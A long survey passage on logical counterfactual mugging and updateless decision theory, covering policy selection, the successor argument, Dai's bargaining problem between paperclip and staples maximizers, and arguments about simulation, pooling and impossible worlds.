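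Martín Soto agreed that additional stages can help in particular cases but argued that they do not solve the problem. More stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to a stage that knows very little. Soto thinks no general rule for *f* can exist. To know exactly which information to use, an agent must either have thought about it for a long time, and so already learned what it wanted to avoid, or have had a lucky starting point.

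The digit above shows how this could happen. If the price of "the digit is 7" takes 5,000 steps to settle near 10 cents, but computing the digit takes only 1,000, then the agent can learn the digit before it knows the odds. Soto's argument is informal but convincing against a rule that works for every problem. It does not exclude a rule that works for most problems an agent will really face, and Soto recommends studying those problems instead of looking for a general theorem.

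Choosing a smaller *f* also doesn't fix every mistake. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows it up only if the agent is crossing as an experiment. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will come to avoid the bridge, however slowly *f* grows. The sketch relies on Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski had not checked it in detail. If the argument is right, policy selection can settle on a bad policy even when early prices favoured a good one.

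### Handing over to a smarter successor

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) attributes the difficulty to the agent becoming cleverer as it learns mathematics. An updateless agent that faces only physical coins is as clever at the start as it will ever be, so it can write down what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the instructions without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics can't list in advance a response to everything it might prove, since the parities of just 100 digits have 2^100 possible combinations, about 10^30. Its early self has to choose a program to run later without fully understanding what that program will do.

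Garrabrant calls this problem robust delegation, in which a weaker agent tries to get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. A human directing an AI has the same problem. To be reflectively consistent, the agent would need one centre of control that is simple enough to operate at the start and still governs its actions once it is much more powerful. In policy selection, that centre is the inductor at step *f*(*n*). Average-reward decision theory leaves control with the latest prices, which reflect more information, but they favour paying only because someone chose a suitable series of problems.

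Policy selection may achieve a limited kind of reflective consistency. Demski thought it likely that the chosen policy would have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could use the inductor's prices to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same. But policy selection locks the agent into the chosen policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use, and did not expect policy selection to provide one.

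*UDT1.01*, a later series of posts, tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent evaluates an act by its ordinary effects plus several other terms. One covers the act's effects on other branches, and another corrects for the earlier self's expectation that its later self would undervalue early commitments. The agent has a limited budget for acting on such considerations, so if they seldom arise, ordinary effects will probably decide what it does. A deal with an impossible world would compete for that budget.

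Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, examine when an agent that could modify its later self would choose not to. They give a short proof that an updateless agent choosing its whole policy at once has no reason to prefer modifying itself. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on behaviour, so any policy that involves self-modification is worth the same as a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. An Omega that alters some of an agent's calculations and overlooks others would violate this assumption, because it could treat two agents with the same policy differently.

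Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and never has to trust a later self. They want a theorem that applies even when the earlier self cannot predict what the later one will do. In their second approach, the agent chooses one act at a time, but the proof needs further assumptions about how well those choices fit together.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their work, points out that the proof for that second kind of agent also assumes logical omniscience. An omniscient agent never doubts a digit of pi, so the theorem doesn't apply to logical coins. The follow-up replaces omniscience with a logical inductor and argues that, under certain conditions on what the agent learns, the benefit the agent expects from modifying itself tends to zero on average over many rounds.

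A low average benefit from self-modification doesn't rule out rare exceptions. If the agent saw a benefit of one unit only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average over the first 1,024 rounds would be about 0.01, but a single large deal could fall in one of those rounds. A more serious limitation is that the proof uses the same round's prices to value both keeping the policy and changing it, while the paperclip maximizer's preference changes between rounds. At step 100 it wants its later self to hand over the universe, but at step 10,000, when the price of "the digit is odd" is $1, it would rather keep the universe.

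## Should the agent keep the deal after it has computed the digit?

The paperclip maximizer makes no mistake in wanting the swap before it knows the digit, or in wanting to keep its universe afterwards. What it should do when the staples maximizer asks depends on whether a plan it would have made before it knew the digit still gives it a reason to act.

### The successor argument

The main case for paying comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted it as a numbered argument under Dai's bargaining problem and restated it in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* Applied to logical counterfactual mugging, with Omega asking for money when the digit is even, the argument goes as follows:

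1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment amounts to writing a successor, a program that will act in one's place.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a successor that will face Omega's offer. The AI can't compute the digit but the successor can, and the AI gets whatever the successor earns.
4. The AI has only one bit to fill in: whether the successor pays if asked.
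5. Filling in "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. So an AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should also pay Omega, even if it can already compute the digit.

Slepnev concluded that the AI's initial uncertainty about mathematics would have to stay "frozen" into its preferences, but also thought the argument might show only that it is odd to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities.

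The fifth step is hard to fault as long as Omega can work out what the successor would do if the digit were even. The AI that writes the successor only has to care about the real world, not impossible ones. Like anyone who bets on a distant digit, it doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even.

The third step also requires the AI to know that the digit is hard to compute. In the discussion of Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), a commenter modelled an agent that relies on short proofs. Omega uses medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof settles the digit. For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would earn under each parity and adds the two amounts. For paying, the amounts are −$100 and +$10,000, which total $9,900.

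Refusing gives a total of zero, but the agent can't prove that. As far as it can tell, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. Omega could then use the principle of explosion to prove that any agent would have paid if the digit were even, and so reward them all. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski replied that an agent could judge from experience, or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that a digit is probably hard to compute. The commenter accepted that this might be enough, in which case the AI could spend a short fixed time choosing a successor and then run it.

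Nesov objected to the fourth step. The AI doesn't know the digit but can refer to it, so it could write a successor that computes the digit and acts on the result. Another participant answered that Omega's request already reveals the digit. Omega requests payment only when the digit is even, so "pay if the digit is even" has the same effect as "always pay", and "pay if the digit is odd" has the same effect as "never pay". The AI therefore has only one bit to choose, which is whether to pay when asked. Slepnev had briefly thought that Nesov's objection defeated the argument, but withdrew the concession. Nesov agreed that there was only one bit, but thought it should be set to "don't cooperate".

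### Does an earlier commitment bind?

The argument depends mostly on its first step. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked for a proof that doing what you would have committed to always works best. The reply was that no such proof can exist, because a world could punish agents for doing so. Another participant thought the rule was still much better than the alternatives, even if nobody could prove it ideal.

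Even if the rule is the best one to build into an AI, an agent already built differently may have no reason to follow it. Slepnev thought a fixed logical prior was very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write. But Dai was asking which decision theory one should follow oneself, which seemed much harder. A commenter on Dai's problem described an agent that notices it is refusing Omega. This needn't be bad news, because it probably means the agent's designers made a poor bet and got lucky. The agent should still make sure that it and its successors pay in future muggings, where it doesn't yet know the outcome.

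Chris Leong made a similar point in an exchange with Demski about ordinary counterfactual mugging. He argued that paying does better on average only if the average includes the branch where the coin landed heads, and that whether the agent should still count that branch is the point in dispute. Demski answered that decision theory is thinking we do ahead of time to guide later decisions, and that anyone who considers the puzzle today can see that both outcomes are possible and that paying is the better policy. Leong replied that this comes close to making the conclusion true by definition.

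Demski's answer doesn't help with an agent that learns of the offer and the outcome at the same time. Leong's example was someone who must lose a hand because this would have saved their life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski compared the sacrifice to giving up a hand for a person who would have done the same for you. The comparison is appealing, but it involves a person who exists, unlike the self whose life would have been saved.

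### Where the agent is and what exists

Nesov's deeper reason for setting the bit to "don't cooperate" was that running a calculator doesn't tell an agent which possible world it is in, because every working calculator in every possible world displays the same digit. By contrast, an agent that opens a closed box and finds it empty can narrow down which world it is in, because the box is full in other worlds.

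Nesov thinks that the coin's heads and tails branches both exist and matter equally, so an agent that sees tails has only learned which branch it is in. An agent that computes an even digit has learned that there is no branch where the digit is odd, so nothing that would happen in such a branch has any value.

An updateless agent normally values each policy once, over a fixed collection of worlds, and no observation changes that value. With a digit of pi, the collection itself is in doubt, so a policy of paying has one value before the calculation and a different one after each possible result. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Nesov compared this to an agent finding out what its own values are. Nesov didn't know how an agent should balance the three valuations, but thought that in this puzzle it should probably refuse to pay.

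The objection depends on treating all possible worlds as real, or at least as equally worth caring about. Someone who thinks that only one world is real learns what exists when a coin lands tails, just as they do by computing the digit, so Nesov's argument gives them no reason to treat the two differently. Another participant imagined a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels just like not knowing the solution. Nesov replied that the puzzle is about how ignorance of mathematics differs from ignorance of one's location, so the safe was not the relevant comparison.

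The objection also doesn't affect the AI in Slepnev's third step, because that AI doesn't yet know which branch is worthless. It still has a good reason to write a successor that keeps the deal. If Nesov is right, the AI would be right to do this even though keeping the deal would be a mistake by the successor's own standards.

### Four agents instead of two

Dai used this conflict to challenge Nesov. At first, Nesov held that agents should coordinate using what they all know now, rather than what they knew when they might have committed. The paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer both know that the digit is odd. A plan based on that knowledge favours the world that exists, and the staples maximizer has nothing to offer there, so the paperclip maximizer keeps everything.

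Dai then asked what this agent would do if Omega explained the arrangement before revealing the digit and offered to replace the agent with an AI that would hand over the universe. At that point, accepting has by far the higher expected value, and Dai could not see how any decision theory would justify declining.

Nesov changed position several times. One answer was that losing access to the larger prize isn't strange, because only the agent without control could receive it, and an agent that knows it has control won't give the prize away. But then learning the digit makes both agents' prospects worse, whatever the digit is, and Nesov thought there should be some way to avoid that.

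Nesov then suggested that four agents are involved:

| | Digit is odd (actual) | Digit is even (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| Has control | Paperclip maximizer | Staples maximizer |
| Asks for control | Staples maximizer | Paperclip maximizer |

To decide jointly, the four agents set aside anything they don't all know, including the digit and who has control. They use what is left to choose a rule, and the best rule for both kinds of maximizer is that whoever has control gives it up. Each agent then recalls what it had set aside and follows the rule. Nesov supposed that the impossible pair would know they were impossible but could still reason. He compared them to the theory that adds to Peano arithmetic the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which people can use without running into a contradiction.

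The impossible pair might not know that they are impossible. Slepnev pointed out in a related discussion that each world looks impossible from the other. If the staples maximizer sees an even digit on its calculator, it will believe that its own world is the real one.

Whether there is a deal depends on who is in the group. Two agents who share knowledge of the digit have no deal, while four agents who don't share it do. In Nesov's picture, the paperclip maximizer would have to accept that agents in an impossible world have a say in the decision before handing over its universe. The picture doesn't show why it should accept that, and Nesov's argument about what exists is a reason not to.

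Nesov ended by telling Dai that he was confused and no longer knew the correct decision. Dai was "in a similar state". Both saw a resemblance to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, where an agent also does worse by using too much information, but Dai thought the right choice was clearer there.

### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

The millionth digit of pi may be as obvious to a successor with enough computing power as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev noticed that Omega would then seem to be demanding $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found it startling that an agent that pays seems to be helping copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

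The example conflates facts that were already obvious to the earlier self with facts that became obvious only later. The earlier self would never have agreed to a deal that depended on the first kind. But it gave the millionth digit a one-half probability of being odd, and at that probability the deal looked good, even if the digit seems obvious now. The successor argument therefore depends on how the fact looked to whoever made the commitment, not on whether it feels obvious at the moment of payment.

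In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter imagined that Omega asks for $1 and says it would have given $100 if the second prime number were 4. The second prime is 3, and the deal is worthwhile only to someone who assigns a probability above 1/101 to its being 4. The commenter first thought that an agent should ignore what it knows about primes and consider how Omega chose the statement. Demski replied that some counterfactual muggings are simply bad deals, and that an agent has no reason to pay for a gain in some world just because Omega considers that world likely.

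Demski then noted, however, that Omega might find out what the agent would do if the second prime were 4 by simulating a copy whose mind it has altered to believe this. If the copy's choice determines whether the real agent gets a prize, and the real agent's choice affects the copy in the same way, the two are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter concluded that the agent probably shouldn't pay unless Omega alters the copy that drastically.

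All this assumes a definite earlier self. A commenter under Dai's problem suggested going back to the first moment when someone could have made a general commitment, which for an AI would be when its programmer wrote it. If the programmer didn't know the millionth digit of pi, the AI may treat it as uncertain. A reader of Slepnev's essay thought the choice of any single moment was arbitrary. Two updateless agents might fail to cooperate just because one fixed its preferences before someone computed the digit and the other fixed them afterwards.

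The choice of moment can reverse the decision. Demski's example is a mugging that depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits and is not prime. Omega asks for $100 and would have paid $10,000 if it were prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, and simple checks raise the odds:

| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
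|---|---|---|
| It has 100 digits | 0.44% | −$56 |
| It is also odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.31% | +$32 |
| A full test shows that it is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

An agent pays Omega if it fixes its policy just after checking for divisibility by 3, but refuses if it fixes its policy earlier or after running the full test. Demski wants an agent to be ignorant enough to pay but not so ignorant that it acts randomly, and he sees no clear line between the two.

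### Who gains when the agent ignores what it knows

Demski separates two reasons for ignoring information. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that leaves the smaller sum behind finds money in the box, so it ends up richer in the same situation where it makes the choice. Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the agent that pays ends up poorer, and the benefit goes to another possible self that it no longer believes in.

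The deal with an impossible world is mixed-upside, because handing over the universe looks good only under a prior that gives enough probability to an even digit. An all-upside choice doesn't depend on the prior in this way, which is a great advantage when nobody can say what the right prior over mathematics is.

A commenter doubted that the gains go to different people in the two cases, since in both the choice benefits some possible selves over others. But an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can make its own unfavourable situation impossible by choosing differently, while the person whom Omega asks for $100 is in that situation whatever they choose. Demski agreed, and added that ruling out situations is a definite improvement in the first case and a gamble in the second.

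Another commenter thought the distinction was irrelevant because reflective consistency requires both kinds of updatelessness. Demski answered that reflective consistency may turn out to be incompatible with logical uncertainty. In that case, researchers might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it. Demski suspected that we really want all-upside updatelessness, with some weaker guarantee for mixed cases.

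### When it helps to look first

Even an agent that intends to pay can ignore too much information. Alex Appel shows this in *Doubts about Updatelessness* with a mugging that depends on a bit. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit 75 per cent of the time.

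An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Suppose it instead checks the auxiliary bit first and pays only if the bit is 1. Half the time the bit is 0, and the agent neither pays nor collects. The other half of the time it expects to earn 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so its overall average is $0.625. Checking first raises the average because the agent declines the deal when the odds are bad.

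This works only if Omega holds the auxiliary bit fixed when considering what the agent would have done. Suppose Omega instead reasons that if the main bit had been 0, the auxiliary bit would have been 0 too. The agent that looked would then have refused, so it never wins the $2. It still loses $1 whenever the auxiliary bit is 1 and the main bit is 0, which happens one time in eight.

| Policy | Omega keeps the auxiliary bit as it was | Omega sets the auxiliary bit to 0 |
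|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Look, and pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |

Appel generalizes the first column by proving that learning a piece of information before choosing a policy never lowers the agent's expected earnings if that information stays the same in everything Omega considers. The proof is the usual one that free information can't hurt, applied to policies instead of acts. It uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor.

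Demski and colleagues give a similar example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. On the next toss, Omega asks for $10 after heads and may give $100 after tails. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it saw, the agent should use them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After 20 heads in 20 practice tosses, the chance of another head is 21/22, so it should refuse. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

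The same condition applies to the AI that writes a successor. Suppose it computes the digit first. If the digit is odd, it writes a successor that would pay, and if the digit is even, it writes one that would refuse. If Omega examines only the finished successor, the AI earns $10,000 half the time and never loses anything. If Omega asks what the AI would have written had the digit been even, the AI earns nothing.

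It is much harder to say what Omega keeps the same when it changes a mathematical fact. An agent facing the 100-digit number would like to use every check that Omega leaves unchanged, but Omega can't make the number prime while keeping it divisible by 3, because no 100-digit multiple of 3 is prime. Demski and colleagues have not found a way to extend their rule to such cases, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

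Appel concludes that these problems are more about controlling the predictor's calculation than about caring for impossible worlds. This reasoning fits an agent that is still choosing its policy, since Omega may actually run that calculation. It is a much weaker reason to pay once Omega has asked, when no prize remains, and it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, whose partner would decide only in the impossible world.

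### A dilemma where paying always wins

Chris Leong tried to justify paying without averaging over branches. In Leong's counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong extended to logical coins in 2020, Omega tells the agent whether a digit is odd or even and asks for $100 in either case. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after hearing the opposite parity.

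| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that never pays gets nothing, so we can compare them without a prior. Leong took this to show that an agent shouldn't consider only its own branch, and concluded that it should also pay in logical counterfactual mugging.

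The first conclusion is more plausible than the second. Demski pointed out that an agent could pay here because paying makes it richer in its own branch, and still refuse Omega's usual offer. Another critic compared the case to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. The agent's answers to "odd" and "even" will almost certainly match, so if it pays, it can expect to find that Omega has rewarded it. It therefore has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about its counterfactual self, whereas caring about that self is the only reason to pay in the mugging.

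Leong conceded this and suggested asking for $200 in one of the cases, so that the agent couldn't assume its two answers would match. But an agent that always pays would then gain $9,800 in that case and $9,900 in the other, so the dilemma would still be what Demski calls all-upside. To turn it into a mugging, Omega would have to stop offering a prize in one of the cases, where the agent would again pay $100 and get nothing.

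Leong makes the logical version coherent by having Omega predict how the agent responds to a report of the digit, and making the digit too hard for the agent to calculate. As in the mugging, an agent that could calculate the digit would do better by paying only when the report is false, because it would get $10,000 and pay nothing.

Demski preferred a more realistic example, the card game from *Embedded Agency*, with a program dealing the cards. The program's output looks random but follows from its starting number, so whether Alice's card is high or low is a mathematical fact that neither player can predict. If her card is low, hiding it helps her only in the case where it is high, which the program's arithmetic rules out. Few poker players would object to hiding it anyway. Bob only needs to understand her strategy, so he doesn't have to evaluate a logical counterfactual. The example makes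 acting for the sake of an impossible outcome look less strange, although poker players also have another reason to hide their cards, because they expect to play many hands.

### The same digit every week

Demski's later *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argued that even an agent that pays at first should eventually stop. In its example, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit. If the digit had been different, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week that the agent would have given it $100. An updateless agent considers each request as good a deal as the first, so it pays forever. Demski expects most people to feel foolish for paying by the hundredth week, especially if the reason is a digit of pi rather than a coin.

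The essay's case for stopping is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes a lot of nonsense. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 50 per cent chance to ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If it ends up on Earth instead, an updateless agent will keep refusing Omega to please lizards it knows aren't there. Demski therefore considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which the agent eventually updates on every fact it learns. An agent that stops paying after ten weeks loses $1,000 if the digit went against it, and would have won $100,000 had the digit gone the other way.

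An imaginary critic in the essay objects that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. Demski replies that an agent has reason to follow its prior only if the prior is a good one, and that people are still working out which prior they endorse. If we were unsure which of two priors described human beliefs, we would want an AI to find out and use the right one rather than compromise between them forever.

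Demski also sketches a compromise in which the two branches bargain. Suppose an agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. If the agent maximizes the product of what it ends up with in each branch, it pays twice. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million, compared with 6.1 million if it pays three times. Demski admits that the branch that pays gets nothing from this bargain, so the bargain would have to be part of some larger agreement.

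One reader of the essay, like Nesov, would treat physical and mathematical facts differently. On this view, an agent should stick to its prior about physical facts but learn about logic and act on what it learns. It would pay after a coin toss and eventually refuse after computing a digit. The reader expected this to imply something like Eventual Learning but had not proved it.

None of this settles how quickly an agent should learn, which determines whether it accepts a single offer. An agent that learns slowly will still pay Omega the first time, but it can refuse later offers. The paperclip maximizer can't limit its losses this way, because keeping the deal even once means giving up its universe.

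## Does the deal need an impossible partner at all?

Paying Omega after computing the digit looks strange because the $10,000 would arrive only in a world that mathematics rules out. Some people have tried to show that a policy of paying earns real money. They suggest that the agent Omega asks may be a copy inside Omega's prediction, or that other agents may be facing the same offer with other digits. If a suggestion like this works in general, an agent can pay without caring about impossible worlds.

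### The agent might be Omega's copy

When a digit is odd, Omega can alter the agent's program so that it calculates an even digit, then run it to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. In a comment on Nesov's puzzle, Dai pointed out that this gives the agent a reason to doubt its own code. An agent that calculates an even digit can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered its program to get that result.

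| | The digit is even | The digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Omega asks for $100 | The real agent | An altered copy |
| What the calculation shows | Even | Even, because Omega changed it |
| What paying does | The real agent loses $100 | The real agent receives $10,000 |

Dai concluded that the agent should act as if it didn't know the digit. The agent can still believe that a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise, because it only lacks knowledge of what the truth is.

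Suppose that odd and even are equally likely beforehand and that Omega runs exactly one copy when the digit is odd. An agent that Omega asks then has a 50% chance of being the copy, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the agent calculated anything. Paying is worthwhile whenever the chance of being the copy is above 1 in 101, so an agent should pay even if it is fairly sure it is real.

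The idea is older than Nesov's puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) argues that the only plausible way to predict a person this well is to simulate their brain. If a mind depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is also conscious, and the person choosing can't rule out being the simulation. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and considers only what their act causes, should then leave the $1,000, because doing so is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking it.

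In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) worked out how far this reasoning extends. They model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time as one that tosses a coin, then either runs a copy of the agent or fills the box at random. If Omega worked this way, a copy would exist in only half of the cases where the digit is odd. An agent that Omega asks to pay would then have a one-third chance of being the copy, and paying would have an expected value of about $3,267.

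Omega could have the same accuracy for a different reason. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) mentions a predictor whose simulation is accurate but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. An Omega with such an assistant always runs a copy when the digit is odd, so the agent's chance of being the copy is again one half. But if the assistant makes a mistake one time in four, the copy's decision to pay raises the real agent's chance of a prize only from 25 to 75 per cent. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450. The agent should pay in both cases, but it can't work out how likely it is to be a copy from Omega's accuracy alone.

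Omega also does not have to run a literal simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is certain to act exactly as an agent does, the agent might treat it as another copy of itself. They prove that an agent that considers only causal effects can then settle on the policy that looks best in advance, provided the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of each act. They also show that no single reasonable view about which copy one might be works for every prediction that changes abruptly. The prediction changes abruptly if, for example, Omega rewards an agent that is certain to pay but treats one that pays 99 times in 100 like one that never pays.

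A copy also needs a reason to care about the real agent's money. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, someone might think that the simulation ends regardless of what the copy decides, so only the real participant has anything at stake. That person should choose as if they were real, which means keeping the $100. The reply is that people change from minute to minute, so anyone this indifferent to a nearly identical mind should also be indifferent to their own future self. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't have this difficulty, because it values paperclips no matter who makes them.

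The agent's doubt about its code doesn't make both columns of the table possible. If the digit is even, Omega never ran an altered copy, and mathematics rules out the case where it did. The agent is like someone betting on a digit they haven't worked out, which nobody finds paradoxical. But the agent needs some real doubt about whether it is the copy, and Omega can make its offer in a way that rules this doubt out.

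In one commenter's version of the deal, everyone starts with 10^5 steps of computation, too few to learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi. At this stage, Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone has 10^100 steps and can compute the digit. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

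Omega makes its estimate while it is as ignorant of the digit as everyone else, so it never has to run a copy with a false digit. The agent that computes an odd digit knows that it is real. Yet if Omega predicts well, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 in advance, and refusing was worth nothing. The earlier and later views of the deal conflict just as they do in Nesov's puzzle, and doubt about one's code doesn't resolve the conflict.

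*Naturalistic Logical Updates* reports an argument by Scott Garrabrant that also begins with the possibility that the agent is a simulation with false logic. He thinks the agent should follow a policy it would have endorsed beforehand, as in other puzzles where people can't tell which of several similar situations they are in, rather than work out how likely it is to be such a simulation. This gives the agent a reason to be updateless but doesn't replace updatelessness. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* also raises the question of how much the argument depends on the details of Omega's computation. The commenter's example suggests that it depends on them a great deal, since an agent that is certain it is real can't use the argument.

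### Could the agent have had different code?

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* uses uncertainty about code to avoid a different impossible world. A robot learns that its program is A, then turns left. Asking what would have happened had it turned right seems to require a world where A produces an output that it doesn't produce. Taylor instead describes a logically consistent world where the robot has another program, B, and finds B when it looks.

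Abram Demski objected that such a world might differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. The most likely worlds in which its program still sends it right may be ones where turning right yields 100. The robot might then turn right because of rewards that exist only in those worlds. Taylor acknowledged the problem but thought the usual alternative was stranger, because it requires imagining that a program that always takes the better path takes the worse one.

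Taylor's proposal doesn't extend to Omega's prize, even if it works for the agent's own choices. The agent could have had a program that pays, but no change to its program would make an odd digit of pi even.

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* leaves even less room for these ideas, because its Omega doesn't predict anyone. The paperclip maximizer could suspect that the digit is really even, and that a staples maximizer with control of a real universe is simulating it with a false digit to see what it would do. With prizes as unequal as Dai's, a probability of about one in ten billion would be enough to justify cooperating. But the story includes no such simulation, so the suspicion would have to come from the paperclip maximizer's other beliefs.

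### Pooling many digits

An agent might consider everyone who receives Omega's offer instead of just itself. About half of all digits are even, so suppose that a thousand agents each face Omega with a different digit, and that 500 of the digits are odd. If all the agents would pay, 500 of them receive $10,000 and the other 500 lose $100, for a total gain of $4.95 million. If none would pay, they get nothing. All of these gains and losses occur in the actual world, where every digit has its true value.

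A participant in Nesov's discussion with Dai made this argument but admitted it was "cheating" to rely on a prior over the Omegas one might meet. Nesov agreed that it was against the rules, because the puzzle is about a single offer and an agent that reasons this way is coordinating with players in other thought experiments. Nesov compared the offers to pies. The best choice for any single pie is to take all of it, and how to divide all possible pies is a different problem. Nesov thought that if the thought experiment can't be isolated from its other instances, its description should include them. The other participant replied that thought experiments are useful precisely because what we decide in them affects what we do elsewhere.

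A later comment pointed out that pooling also has a gap. Each request is paired with a prize that depends on the same digit, so an agent's choice about one digit doesn't affect the prize for another. If a single agent with an even digit refused, the group's total would rise by $100.

But the agent rarely has a reason that applies only to its own digit. It wants to refuse because it has calculated that the digit is even, and any of the other agents would have the same reason if Omega asked them to pay. If they all acted on it, every Omega with an odd digit would conclude that its agent would have refused and would withhold the prize, so the total would fall from $4.95 million to nothing. Pooling therefore gives the agent a reason to pay if its choice is evidence of how the others choose, which ordinary acausal trade also requires.

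An agent that doesn't know why Omega picked this digit may be certain that the digit is even and still think Omega could easily have picked an odd one. Paying would then be good policy for the same reason as when Omega tosses a coin.

Pooling can also cover Dai's bargaining problem. One reader thought that the paperclip maximizer should hand over its universe, "but not because of anything to do with logical uncertainty". Omega presumably sets up such games in many universes, with the roles reversed in about half of them. Staples maximizers in those universes would give up control for the same reason, which would lead to enormous numbers of real paperclips. The digit of pi is then irrelevant, because Omega could simply find two agents with unrelated goals and offer one of them a choice between a small gain for itself and a huge gain for the other.

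This replaces the impossible partner with an ordinary distant one. If the prizes are as unequal as they are in Dai's example, the trade is again worthwhile for the paperclip maximizer even if there is only a tiny chance that handing over its universe will bring about a return gift.

The reader also noticed cases where pooling fails. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips and as few staples as possible, and the other wants the reverse. Every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so swapping control across many universes benefits neither. The reader's argument also relies on the agent's goal being unconnected to the digit that decides who has control. Suppose the agent instead wants pieces of paper that say "the millionth digit of pi is odd", and every Omega that deals with it gives it control because that digit is odd. Then there is no universe with the roles reversed, and nobody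 to return the favor.

### One world and one fixed digit

In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev proposed a test case that excludes all these other players. The agent cares about only one world, where Omega is built to use the millionth digit of pi, so there are no other digits to average over. If the digit is even, the only real request costs the agent $100, and no one in that world ever receives the $10,000.

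Slepnev put this case to a participant, who tried to reintroduce chance by asking where the world came from. If the laws of physics produced the world, the participant was willing to treat the digit like an ordinary coin toss.

Asking about the world's origin helps an agent that is still assigning probabilities, but not one that cares only about this world and has already computed the digit. Worlds with other digits might have come from the same process, but the agent doesn't value anything in them. If it still pays, it does so either because it follows a policy that looked good before the calculation or because it cares about what would have happened if the digit had been odd.

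### Influencing what Omega computes

In Appel's explanation, an agent might pay because it can influence the computation Omega runs. That computation runs on a real machine, even when it concerns a false digit. Appel developed the idea by asking what a universal inductor, which receives no theorems, would do in a mugging where Omega asks for $1 if a distant digit has one value and pays $2 if it has the other.

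Garrabrant also notes in *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* that a powerful inductor of this kind can predict the digits of pi. It can therefore predict whether Omega will pay before it chooses a policy. If Omega is going to pay, the inductor can adopt a policy of giving up the $1 and collect the payment without losing anything, because Omega will never ask for the $1. If Omega is going to ask, the inductor can adopt a policy of refusing and keep its $1.

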